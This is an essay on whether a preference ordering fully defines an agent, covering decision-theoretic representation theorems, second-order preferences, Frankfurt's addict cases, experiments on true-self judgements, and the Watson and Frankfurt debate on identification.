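# Second-order preferences and whether a preference ordering fully defines an agent

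## What a preference ordering is and what it is claimed to settle

A preference ordering is one agent's ranking of options from least to most preferred, with ties allowed. Economists and decision theorists use this ranking, together with the agent's beliefs, as their standard description of a decision-maker. The description leaves out where the ranking came from, what having it feels like, and whether the agent approves of it.

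That last omission matters because people judge their own preferences. A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining but wish she preferred abstaining. Philosophers and economists call this wish a second-order preference, and since the 1970s they have argued over what it means for the standard description. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used imagined cases of people at odds with their own desires to build an account of persons. The economist Amartya Sen objected that a single ranking could not serve all the purposes other economists used it for. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey tried to fit preferences about preferences into an ordinary ranking. How much of an agent a ranking captures depends on what it ranks and what people want to infer from it.

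### Orderings and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, because a person can desire a holiday on its own but can prefer it only to something else. The set of things the agent compares is the domain of the ordering. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the domain is three holiday destinations, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and the agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam.

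Write X ≼ Y for "the agent finds Y at least as preferable as X", and X ≺ Y for "the agent strictly prefers Y to X". Theorists normally assume two things about the relation:

- Completeness: for any options X and Y in the domain, X ≼ Y or Y ≼ X. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: for any options X, Y and Z, if X ≼ Y and Y ≼ Z, then X ≼ Z.

Completeness is easy to accept when the options are three holidays, but much harder when they are of very different kinds. Someone may have no idea whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires her to decide. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists ask only that she could fill the gaps in her ranking without violating the other conditions.

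The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she holds a ticket to Amsterdam, she will pay a small fee to swap it for Bangkok, another to swap that for Cardiff, and a third to get Amsterdam back. She then has the ticket she started with and has paid three fees. The argument assumes that each swap is worth at least some small fee to her, however much she has already paid, and critics have questioned that assumption.

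An ordering that meets both conditions is easy to turn into numbers. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman imagines an agent who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. Completeness guarantees that every option has a row, and transitivity guarantees that none needs two. Any numbering that gives higher rows higher numbers is an ordinal utility function. The holidays could be numbered 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 5,000. Utility in this sense is an option's place in the ranking, rather than pleasure, usefulness or anything people pursue.

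Ordinal utilities give the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them. To measure those gaps, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, added lotteries to the options an agent ranks. Suppose an agent can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and she becomes indifferent when the chance of Cardiff reaches 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying each utility by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 4 and 5, which represent the same preferences equally well.

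Two people can agree on every one of these comparisons, lotteries included, and still feel very differently about the options. One may love Cardiff, while the other dislikes all the options and ranks Cardiff first only because it is the least bad.

### What a representation theorem proves

The Bangkok calculation assumed that the agent values a lottery at the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. A representation theorem does not need that assumption. It starts from premises about only the pattern of the agent's preferences and shows that some set of numbers reproduces that pattern.

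Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed two conditions beyond completeness and transitivity. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if the agent finds B at least as good as A, then replacing A with B in a lottery over A and C, with the probabilities unchanged, gives a lottery she finds at least as good as the original. They proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if she ranks every lottery by its expected utility under some utility function. A lottery's expected utility is the sum, over all its prizes, of each prize's probability times its utility. Her preferences determine the utility function except for its zero and unit.

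Leonard Savage went further in 1954 by deriving probabilities from preferences instead of supplying them. The options in his theory are acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella yields a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not. From preferences among acts that satisfy his axioms, Savage derived a utility function and a unique probability function, which he took to represent the agent's beliefs. The derivation relies on the idea that if you would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, you presumably think heads more likely. As Easwaran observes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, standard decision theory starts from rational preference and constructs probability and utility from it.

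Representation theorems are mathematical results, and Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, points out that their components and their bearing on rationality can be interpreted in several ways. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems do not establish that a rich enough ordering contains the agent's whole mind, or even the part that matters for choice. A bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, although it is not one. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in peril and is confident that a certain course of action will put her there, yet he prefers the course that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same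 probabilities and utilities as before the blow, but they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

One could reply that nobody could be in Holmes's condition, because beliefs, desires and preferences cannot diverge so completely. That may be true, but it is a further claim about minds that does not follow from any theorem. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the claim faces a problem whether it is empirical or a stipulation. If it is empirical, the evidence looks bad, since people regularly break the axioms. The best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You can have $2,400 whatever the draw, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. But when both options are changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, many of the same people switch to the riskier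 one. The independence axiom rules out this switch, because both options changed in the same way. If the claim is a stipulation, and "utility" simply means whatever number the theorem assigns, then it needs a separate argument to show that utility has anything to do with what the person wants.

Some economists still defend expected utility as a description of behaviour, so the empirical half of the dilemma can be disputed. But there is indisputably a logical gap between satisfying the axioms and being an expected-utility maximiser. If an agent's preference ordering satisfies the axioms, some possible expected-utility maximiser would have the same preferences, but it does not follow that the agent is one.

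A second gap remains even if we grant that the agent maximises expected utility. *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* examines how far a rational preference order constrains the pairs of beliefs and utilities that fit it. The constraint is tight in Savage's setting but looser in Jeffrey's, where the agent ranks propositions instead of acts. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem for Jeffrey's setting in the 1960s, and under its conditions the same ordering can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

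### Preference as choice and preference as judgement

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, so that economists could stop talking about mental states they couldn't observe. On this view, known as revealed preference theory, an agent who picks x when she could have had y shows that she prefers x or is indifferent between them. Economists can construct a complete and transitive ranking from her choices if, having chosen x when y was available, she never chooses only y from a set that contains both. Completeness then needs no separate assumption, because people always end up doing something.

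Hausman rejects defining preference by choice, mainly because choices depend on beliefs. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He could in fact have eloped with her, so if choice defines preference, he preferred death to eloping with Juliet. But he had no such preference, and he took the poison because he falsely believed she was dead. Hausman also objects that people have preferences about things they cannot choose. When Mr Darcy is deciding whether to propose to Elizabeth Bennet, he cares very much whether she will accept, although he cannot choose her answer. Nobody can predict what he will do without knowing that preference.

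The philosopher Johanna Thoma has defended a version of the choice-based view on which the agent's beliefs help to define the options. On this account, Romeo chose between death and life without Juliet. Hausman answers that an observer then cannot tell what anyone has chosen without first finding out what they believe. This objection seems decisive against Samuelson's original aim of sticking to observable behaviour, but it is less damaging to an economist who only wants to leave the psychology of preference to others.

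Hausman holds that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations, where "total" means that they rank options with respect to everything the agent considers relevant. In everyday speech, we might say that Bonnie would prefer to go out with her friends but stays at home because she promised to babysit. An economist would say that Bonnie prefers to stay at home because she promised. The economist treats the promise as one of the reasons for her preference, not as something that competes with it. A total evaluation need not be careful, and it may rest on a few largely irrelevant features of the options.

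The two definitions treat the reluctant smoker differently. If preference is actual choice, her wish to prefer abstaining counts as a preference only if she gets to choose something that affects her preferences, such as a drug that would remove the craving. If preference is judgement, the wish can count even if she never gets such a choice. But under Hausman's definition, if her disapproval of smoking has some influence on whether she lights up, her total ranking of smoking and abstaining already includes that disapproval along with the craving it opposes, and nobody can separate the two by looking at the ranking.

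### Four versions of the sufficiency principle

Theorists have made several claims for preference orderings, which we can group under the label "sufficiency principle", though this is not an established term. The principle says that a theory of an agent needs only the agent's preference ordering and beliefs. People have held the claims separately, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

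The choice version is that, given beliefs and available options, the ordering settles what the agent does. Hausman (2011), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, attributes this view to economists, for whom "nothing competes with preferences in determining choices". If preferences are total evaluations, this is nearly true by definition, since everything that influences choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, counts as part of the preference. This risks making explanations that appeal to preferences empty. Saying only that an agent chose x because she preferred x explains very little, so economists must also show how preferences among actions depend on preferences among their consequences.

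According to the rationality version, the ordering also settles whether the agent acts rationally. She does if her preferences and beliefs meet the formal conditions and she picks an option that she ranks no lower than any other she believes is open to her. The economist Andreu Mas-Colell and his co-authors take roughly this view in a standard textbook, which defines rational preferences as those that are complete and transitive. A well-known difficulty is the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of someone who is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. His preferences look irrational even though they could be perfectly consistent.

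The welfare version identifies what is good for the agent with what ranks higher in her ordering. This view fits normative economics, whose objective, as Hausman describes it, is to help people move up their preference ranking. Some philosophers go further and hold that satisfying preferences is the only thing of intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences reports that few people believe this of all preferences, though a number of authors defend refined versions. Hausman's definition makes the unrefined view harder to believe. The more an ordering includes (promises, loyalties, hopes about elections on the other side of the world), the less reason there is to expect that satisfying it will benefit the person who holds it. Bonnie, for example, ranks babysitting first, though she may well have a worse evening if she does it.

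The last version is the identity version, on which agents with the same ordering and the same beliefs are, for the purposes of theory, the same agent. Hardly anyone states it so directly. The closest views are those that Meacham and Weisberg call characterizational representationalism, on which representation theorems give content to talk of degrees of belief and utilities. Many economists have been sympathetic for a different reason, because they are sceptical of any talk about desires and beliefs that goes beyond what preferences can establish. Holmes after the blow to his head is a counterexample if his condition is possible. The two travellers who rank Cardiff first with such different attitudes are a more ordinary counterexample.

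The reluctant smoker fits the choice version because she ranks smoking above abstaining, and she smokes. Her choice is no evidence that smoking is good for her, or that her ranking is all a theory should record about her.

### Preferences about preferences, and the question of domain

A first-order preference is a preference between things that are not themselves the agent's preferences, such as drinks or holidays. A second-order preference is a preference between having one preference and having another. Suppose a smoker prefers smoking (S) to abstaining (A), written A ≺ S, but would rather prefer abstaining. Her second-order preference is then (A ≺ S) ≺ (S ≺ A). The two preferences do not contradict each other, because only the first compares smoking with abstaining. Economists have used other names for the same attitude, and *Preference over preferences*, a recent economics paper, lists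 "meta preference" among its keywords.

A desire to have a desire differs from a second-order preference because desires are not comparative, though writers often confuse the two. A man may want to feel some desire to smoke, out of curiosity about what smokers feel, without wanting to prefer smoking to abstaining. Conversely, a heavy drinker may think it better to prefer beer to whisky than the reverse, while wanting neither preference. Frankfurt's second-order volition, wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act, differs from both.

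Whether a preference ordering can represent second-order preferences depends on its domain. Suppose the domain is smoking, chewing gum and abstaining. A contented smoker and a smoker who wishes she preferred to abstain may rank these options in the same order, with the same utilities, and behave identically whenever they choose among them. No theorem about that domain could recover the difference between the two smokers, because they differ in what they want to prefer, and the domain doesn't include preferences.

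The natural remedy is to enlarge the set of things the agent ranks. Economists usually take the objects of preference to be bundles of goods, while most philosophers take them to be propositions, and "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is a proposition that an agent could rank like any other. Economists also have their own reason to enlarge the set. Kenneth Arrow held that the description of an option must include "everything that matters to the agent", because otherwise a person's ranking of coffee and beer would change between breakfast and a hot afternoon. If the smoker cares what attitude she smokes with, then by Arrow's standard, smoking contentedly and smoking while wishing she preferred not to are two different options.

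However, anyone who may describe options as finely as they like can make almost any pattern of preference consistent. In Allais's problem, the violation of independence disappears if winning nothing when one could have had $2,400 for certain is treated as a different outcome from simply winning nothing. To keep the axioms from becoming empty, the philosopher John Broome proposed that outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Applying this rule to the smoker requires deciding whether it is rational to care which preferences one acts on, which the axioms alone cannot settle.

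Savage's framework has a more technical problem. His theorem needs an ordering of every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and when outcomes are described in detail, many of these assignments are nonsense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives the example of an act that yields "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" in a state where the weather is cold. Similarly, if states and outcomes both include the agent's attitudes, the smoker must rank an act that has her smoking contentedly in a state where she is discontented. Jeffrey's theory does not require preferences over such combinations, so it is a more promising basis for a ranking that includes the agent's own preferences. But a proposition about her preferences would still be just one more item in that ranking. Its position would show how much she would welcome its being true, and she might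 welcome it only because cigarettes are expensive.

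## Imagined cases of people at odds with their own desires

The best-known examples of people who differ in what they want to want come from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971). Frankfurt thought philosophers had misused the word "person". P. F. Strawson had defined a person as anything to which we can ascribe both states of consciousness and bodily characteristics, which includes many animals. Frankfurt looked for the difference between persons and other animals in the structure of the will. Many animals want things, and some even seem to deliberate, but as far as he could tell, only humans also want to have or to lack particular desires.

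He wrote about desires and never mentioned preference orderings. We have to restate his cases in terms of preferences before we can use them against the claim that an ordering fully defines an agent, and some of the difficulties come from restating them.

### The physician who wants a craving

Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and believes he could help them more if he understood what it is like to desire the drug, so he wants to desire it himself. He wants to be somewhat inclined to take it, not just to feel the sensations that addicts feel, because a desire is an inclination to act. But he does not want to take the drug, and he may even arrange things so that he cannot get any if the craving arrives. Giving him the drug today need not satisfy any desire he has.

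Wanting to want something, then, does not imply wanting it. Frankfurt contrasts the physician with a man who wants the desire to concentrate on his work to be what motivates him. This man must already want to concentrate, since he cannot coherently want to be motivated by a desire he does not have. (There may be odd exceptions, such as someone who admires a friend so much that he wants to be motivated by whatever motivates the friend, without knowing what it is.) But the man's desire to concentrate may still fail to motivate him, as when he sits down at his desk and gives in to an urge to read the news.

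Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves someone to act, or would move them if they acted. The man at his desk has a second-order volition, because he wants a particular desire to be his will. The physician has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in its favour, since he wants to feel the craving without being moved to act by it.

An economist could describe the physician with an ordinary ranking if the options specify whether he has a craving. The physician ranks abstaining with a craving above abstaining without one, and presumably ranks giving in below both. He does not want to prefer taking the drug to abstaining. If preferences are whatever determines choice, as Hausman understands them, then wanting to prefer the drug would mean wanting to act on the craving. Second-order preferences are therefore closer to second-order volitions than to second-order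 desires in general.

People who dislike their own habits may care more about what they do than about what they feel. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan, writing about her years as a smoker, recalls that she objected to the habit and its ill effects. She would have been satisfied to give up smoking and keep the desire. She thinks Frankfurt would agree that someone can have a volition against smoking without wanting the urge to disappear, as long as they don't act on it.

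### Three addicts

Frankfurt's addicts all have the same physiological addiction, and all of them inevitably give in when the desire for the drug returns.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt holds that by forming this volition, the addict identifies himself with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the craving. Both desires are literally his, but because he identifies with only one, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own and that he takes it against his will.

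The wanton addict does not care whether his craving for the drug or his aversion to it is stronger. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's term for any agent who has desires but no second-order volitions. The wanton addict can feel the same conflict as the unwilling addict, and he can reason well about how to get the drug. Wantons include all animals with desires, all very young children and perhaps some adults, and other adults can sometimes act wantonly. Greenspan gives the example of her cat, Rambo, who sometimes comes when she calls, sometimes only moves his tail and sometimes ignores her. He may have reasons, such as not wanting his claws clipped, but she doubts that he has any view on whether he wants to act on them.

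A wanton is not a person by Frankfurt's definition, even if he has second-order desires like the physician's. Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that this usage is "somewhat arbitrary", since for some purposes it would be better to count a wanton with such desires as a person.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving faded he would try to bring it back. On Frankfurt's account, someone has a free will only when it is up to him which of his desires moves him. The willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Yet he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because the craving moves him for two reasons: he is addicted, and he wants it to move him. He may therefore be morally responsible for taking it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the willing and unwilling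 addicts are an unusual pair, since neither controls what he does. Theories that base moral responsibility on whether an action expresses the agent's self can distinguish the two, but theories that base it on control cannot.

A person may also have desires about their second-order desires, and in theory the series has no end. Frankfurt thought a decisive commitment to one first-order desire ends the series, because the commitment "resounds" through the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Gary Watson objected that higher-order desires have no special authority, and Frankfurt later revised his account.

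### What the addicts prove about orderings

Write T for taking the drug and A for abstaining. The argument against preference orderings then runs as follows:

1. All three addicts rank T above A and have the same beliefs about the drug.
2. All three take the drug whenever they choose between T and A.
3. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to move him, the willing addict wants his craving to move him, and the wanton addict does not care.
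4. A complete theory of an agent would record this difference.
5. Therefore, an ordering of T and A, even together with the agent's beliefs, is not a complete theory of an agent.

Frankfurt stipulates the third premise, but the first is more doubtful. The unwilling addict could reasonably say that he prefers abstaining and that the craving forces him to take the drug. An economist could agree and treat an irresistible craving as a constraint, like a lack of money. On this reading, A was never available to the unwilling addict, so we can't infer his preferences from his taking the drug, and he and the willing addict rank T and A differently after all.

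The argument still works if the craving is weaker. By her own account, Greenspan had enough control over her smoking for it to count as voluntary, even when she was under pressure to finish a paper. A smoker like that could have abstained, but she smoked. If preferences are total evaluations that settle choice, she ranked smoking above abstaining, just as the contented smoker did. Someone who takes preferences to be considered judgements can still say that she preferred to abstain. But then she smoked against her preference, so the choice version of the sufficiency principle is false.

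If we grant the premises, these cases count most strongly against the identity version. The three addicts share an ordering and beliefs, yet Frankfurt regards only the willing and unwilling ones as persons. The cases also count against the welfare version, because the willing and unwilling addicts both get the option they rank first, but the unwilling addict has a frustrated desire that the willing addict lacks. Frankfurt holds that people would want a free will because having one satisfies desires of this kind.

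These cases count against the rationality version only if it also requires a rational agent's desires to agree with its higher-order desires. Frankfurt doesn't require this, and he allows that a wanton may have highly developed rational faculties.

As for the choice version, it holds up under the total-evaluation reading as long as T and A are the only options. Suppose a doctor now offers a pill that ends the craving for good. The unwilling addict takes it and the willing addict refuses, and nobody could have predicted this from their ranking of T and A. (The wanton addict might take the pill too, if the drug had become expensive, so taking it would not prove that someone has a second-order volition.)

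Adding the pill enlarges the domain, and a defender of orderings can enlarge it from the start. Let the options specify which desire is in charge as well as what the addict does:

- (T, craving): he takes the drug because he craves it.
- (A, craving): he still craves the drug and abstains only because he cannot get any.
- (A, resolve): he abstains because his desire to abstain has won.

At the moment he gives in, the unwilling addict ranks three outcomes, from worst to best: abstaining while the craving controls him, taking the drug while the craving controls him, and abstaining while his resolve controls him. The willing addict ranks taking the drug while the craving controls him highest. Both think that taking the drug is better than abstaining while the craving controls them, but only the willing addict wants it to control him. Both rankings can be complete and transitive. Jeffrey later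 built a similar ranking for a smoker.

So the cases show that a ranking of drug options is not enough to define an agent, but some richer ranking might be. To show that no ranking is enough, we would need two agents who agree on every comparison, including those involving their own desires, and still differ in a way that matters.

The wanton addict comes closest to supplying one half of such a pair. He has never considered whether he wants a different desire in charge, so he has no preference between (T, craving) and (A, resolve). A complete ordering allows ties but not missing preferences. Frankfurt warns against calling the wanton neutral, because this would suggest that he finds his conflicting desires equally acceptable, when he has no opinion of them. An agent who has thought the matter over and decided that either desire would do differs from the wanton, yet a complete ordering gives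 both agents a tie. A theorist can distinguish them by leaving a gap in the wanton's ordering, but then the ordering is no longer complete for options that involve the agent's own desires.

### Why the craving seems foreign

The argument about orderings requires only that the difference between the addicts be worth recording. Frankfurt made the stronger claim that the desire the unwilling addict sides with is more truly his own. This seems obvious to many readers, and psychologists have tried to find out why.

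Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, proposed that people's own moral opinions play a large part in their judgments about someone's true self. In the paper's first study, 130 people read short descriptions of someone whose way of life had changed. Some changes were for the better, some for the worse and some neutral, such as a switch between dogs and cats. The researchers varied the direction, so some participants read about someone leaving alcoholism behind and others about someone falling into it. Participants then said whether the change came from the person's "true self" (the deepest, most essential aspect of his being), his "surface self" (the things he learned from society or others), or neither. They attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, later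 reconstructed the original materials with the researchers' help.

In the second study, 201 liberals and conservatives read about changes that one side or the other would welcome. In one example, quoted by Big Think, Jim used to be homosexual but is now married to a woman and no longer has sex with men. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that something deep within Jim had always been calling him to stop having sex with men, and that this true self had emerged. They were more inclined to attribute a change to the true self when it fitted their own politics, though the effect was small.

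Lee and Feldman ran both studies again with 803 Americans and registered their plan before collecting data. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the four bad ones and 1.46 of the four neutral ones. Moral direction explained about half as much of the variation as in the original study (a partial eta squared of 0.20, against 0.39). The alcoholism item, the nearest to Frankfurt's addicts, had one of the clearest results. The good change was attributed to the true self by 267 of 408 people (65%), and the bad change by 139 of 395 (35%). The political effect was much larger than in the original. On a nine-point scale, liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 and the conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63.

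The tendency is far from universal, however. Lee and Feldman's participants also attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self, and two of the eight moral items did not fit the pattern. The direction of the change made no reliable difference for a romantic partner, and the result was reversed for a boss: 233 of 395 people attributed a change for the worse to the true self, compared with 180 of 408 for a change for the better.

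The main limitation for a reader of Frankfurt is that these vignettes describe changes in what someone does or believes, but not what the person wants to want. The results show that moral approval can make a way of living seem to come from someone's true self even when no second-order desires are described. They don't show what people think when moral approval and second-order desires conflict.

Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, discusses the real case of Mark Pierpont, an evangelical preacher who encouraged gay people to seek a "cure" while fighting his own attraction to men, which he considered sinful. His desires had the same structure as the unwilling addict's. Yet many people would have told him to be true to himself, meaning that he should stop fighting his attraction. In an experiment about a man in the same position, prejudiced participants were less likely to count his attraction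 as part of his true self.

### Turning the addict around

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, compares the familiar case of an unwilling addict with its reverse. In the familiar case, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she did not, and many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In the reverse case, she has a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she did not, because many of her friends use it and she wants to fit in. People tend to think that this aversion is part of her true self, even though she rejects it too.

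In a third version, neither desire is for something bad. Sandra is a student who stays up at night reading about one subject, but whenever she reflects on it, she concludes that she ought to study another, and she wants to stop wanting the first. According to Knobe, most people see the desire she rejects as more a part of her true self than the one she endorses on reflection. He concludes that philosophers have misunderstood their own intuition about the addict. In his view, the craving seems foreign because it is a desire for heroin, not because the addict rejects it.

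Knobe gives no samples, measures or figures for the three cases, so they are best read as an expert's report of what people generally say. If the report is right, rejecting a desire is not enough to make it seem foreign, since Sandra rejects a desire in every version and it seems foreign only when it is a craving for heroin. Rejection may still make a difference, but testing that would require comparing the Sandra who rejects her aversion to heroin with another who is glad of it, and the three cases don't include that comparison.

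The reversed case also changes two things at once, because Sandra's wish to lose her aversion is a wish for something bad and comes from social pressure. Newman and colleagues defined the surface self as what a person has learned from society or others, so people might attribute her wish to the surface self because of its social origin. A version that separated the two changes would give her a private reason to want heroin.

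*The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports four experiments on conflicts within one person, with 3,399 American adults. Participants' judgements about which preference was authentic differed predictably between normative and other contexts. Those who believed more firmly in a good true self followed this pattern more closely. Participants' judgements also changed when the researchers altered what they knew about the person's true self, which is better evidence of a cause than any correlation. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) had already used belief in a good true self to explain why people's moral opinions affect whether they think someone is happy or weak-willed.

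Nobody has settled why people hold this belief. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, Origgi suggested that the idea of a true self serves to defend our reputation, and Deroy suggested that it resembles a general optimism about human morality. The psychologist Nina Strohminger answered that people show the same bias when they judge others. This is evidence against the reputation theory, but much weaker evidence against general optimism, which would also extend to other people.

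### Whether the intuition is correct

Experiments of this kind can show what leads people to call a desire part of someone's true self, but not whether they are right to do so. Schlegel, a researcher who studies the true self, traces belief in a true self to essentialism, the habit of explaining things by a hidden, unchanging nature. In Texas A&M University's *the psychology behind just be yourself*, she warns that such reasoning "by no means guarantees accuracy". But people can hold false beliefs about something that exists. A contributor to the Cognition and Culture discussion points out that the Vikings thought lightning was bolts hurled by Thor, yet their word for it still referred to lightning.

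The experiments can weaken one piece of evidence for Frankfurt's theory of identification. If readers agree with him about the unwilling addict only because they disapprove of heroin, their agreement does not support the theory. Frankfurt also says that second-order volitions need not rest on moral grounds and may even be capricious. He therefore has to accept that if the reversed Sandra decisively wants a desire for heroin to move her, she identifies with that desire, however sure other people are that her aversion reflects her true self. A defender of Frankfurt could reply that those people are reporting which desire is better for her, which was never his question.

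The case against narrow orderings does not depend on how that dispute is settled, and it does not require an example of addiction. A classmate of Sandra, the student in Knobe's example, could rank the two subjects as she does, read the same books late into the night and be happy to do so. The two students would still differ, because only Sandra would be glad to lose interest, and we can see this without knowing which of her desires comes from her true self.

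## Whether a higher-order preference speaks for the agent

On Frankfurt's account, Sandra the student identifies with her interest in the second subject if she decisively wants that interest to move her to act. But this want is itself one of her desires. Even if an ordering included both it and her preference for the first subject, we could tell which one speaks for her only if being about another preference gives a preference more authority.

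### One more desire in the contest

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, denied that a higher-order preference speaks for the agent. Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which of his desires moves him, and Watson asked whether someone could also be a wanton about second-order desires. A man might want his ambition to move him, also want his affection for his family to move him, and not care which of these second-order desires wins. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders".

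The unwilling addict wants to abstain, and he also wants that desire to determine what he does. This second desire, his volition, may make abstaining more likely, but so would a stronger first-order desire to abstain. Frankfurt needs to explain why taking the drug against his volition is a defeat for the addict himself, and not just for two of his desires.

A higher-order volition doesn't speak for the agent merely because it is about a desire. A man may want his neighbour to lose interest in the drums, but this gives him no authority over her interest. His wishes about his own desires may have such authority, but only because the wishes are his. An addict's craving is also his, so ownership can't explain why his wish to be rid of the craving would speak for him and the craving would not.

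Sometimes a person should give up the higher-order desire rather than the desire it opposes. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined wanting a Porsche, wanting not to want it, and concluding that he ought to get rid of the second desire because it was spoiling his fun.

Watson also thought that Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards. When people decide what to do, they usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and they may settle on something they had no desire for before. Suppose a woman concludes that she should take a job abroad. She will then want her desire to go, rather than her reluctance to leave home, to move her to act. This second-order volition comes from her judgement about the job, and so does any authority it has.

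This second argument is weaker than the first, because people sometimes begin with their desires. Someone who has just lost his temper with his children may ask what sort of father he wants to be before he asks what to do. Watson claims only that practical judgements are generally about actions, and his point about contenders doesn't depend on how often they are.

### Third and higher orders

If second-order desires needed support, Frankfurt could appeal to third-order desires. Suppose a smoker prefers smoking but wishes she preferred abstaining. She realises that she has this wish only because she fears what her colleagues think, and she would rather be content with her preference for smoking. If higher-order preferences always override lower-order ones, her third-order preference restores the authority of her preference for smoking, and a fourth-order preference could remove it again.

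People rarely keep forming desires of higher and higher orders. Frankfurt said that common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop them. But fatigue explains only why someone stops reflecting, not why the last desire she formed before she got tired should speak for her.

The difficulty is more general than these examples. Suppose a desire is fully an agent's own only if a higher-order volition endorses it. If that volition must also be fully her own, she needs another above it, and so on without end. If it need not be, a desire that she merely finds in herself can make another desire hers. Frankfurt could reply that something other than a further volition makes the endorsing volition hers. But that other thing would then explain identification, and it might apply to the first-order desire directly.

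### Decision and satisfaction

Frankfurt later accepted that a desire does not gain authority just by being of a higher order. Rostbøll's *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) traces the two explanations Frankfurt gave instead of where that authority comes from. *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, from the 1980s, relies on the idea of a decision, while *The Faintest Passion*, from 1992, relies on the absence of any interest in change.

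Frankfurt explained the first answer with an analogy. Someone solving an arithmetic problem can always check her answer again, but at some point she adopts it without reservation because she expects that any further accurate check would confirm it. Stopping there is not arbitrary, since she has no conflict or doubt left to resolve. He thought that a person can commit himself to a desire in the same way, and that doing so makes the desire fully his own.

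In Frankfurt's analogy, the arithmetic problem has a right answer, and each check is evidence of what it is. For the analogy to hold, there must be something that further reflection about a desire would keep confirming. If reflection confirms that the object of the desire is worth pursuing, then the desire gets its authority from a judgement of worth, as Watson said. If it confirms only that the person would go on wanting the same thing, then a stubborn man could pass the test with a desire he had never seriously examined.

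People can also make decisions that they do not identify with, as Rostbøll notes, citing the philosopher Michael Bratman. A man might decide to embrace his ambition and find the next day that the decision feels as if his father made it for him. He then needs a reason to side with the decision, just as he needed one to side with the ambition.

In 1992 Frankfurt therefore dropped the requirement that a person do anything to identify with a desire. He still held that the person must have a higher-order desire that endorses it, but he added that the person must be satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied is "simply having no interest in making changes". The regress cannot start because satisfaction is a state of the person's whole psychology, not a further attitude that would need its own endorsement.

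In terms of preferences, this condition is that a satisfied agent does not strictly prefer any alternative to her second-order preferences. Someone who has examined her wish to prefer abstaining and approves of it meets the condition, but so does someone who has never thought about that wish. The condition therefore does not distinguish approval from having no opinion, and Frankfurt used that distinction to separate persons from wantons.

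Rostbøll concludes that Frankfurt may have stopped the regress, but only by making the free person look very much like the wanton. The comparison is not quite exact, since the wanton addict has no second-order volitions to be satisfied with. But a satisfied person can relate to her second-order volitions in the same way the wanton relates to his cravings, which was Watson's original complaint.

Frankfurt anticipated this, and wrote that the absence of any interest in change must not be "wantonly unselfconscious". Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, an essay in a student philosophy journal, asks how an absence can be reflective if the agent need not do or think anything. Frankfurt could reply that the agent must have examined her desires and found no wish to change them. This condition is reasonable, but it brings reflection back into the account, and he would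 have to say how much reflection is enough.

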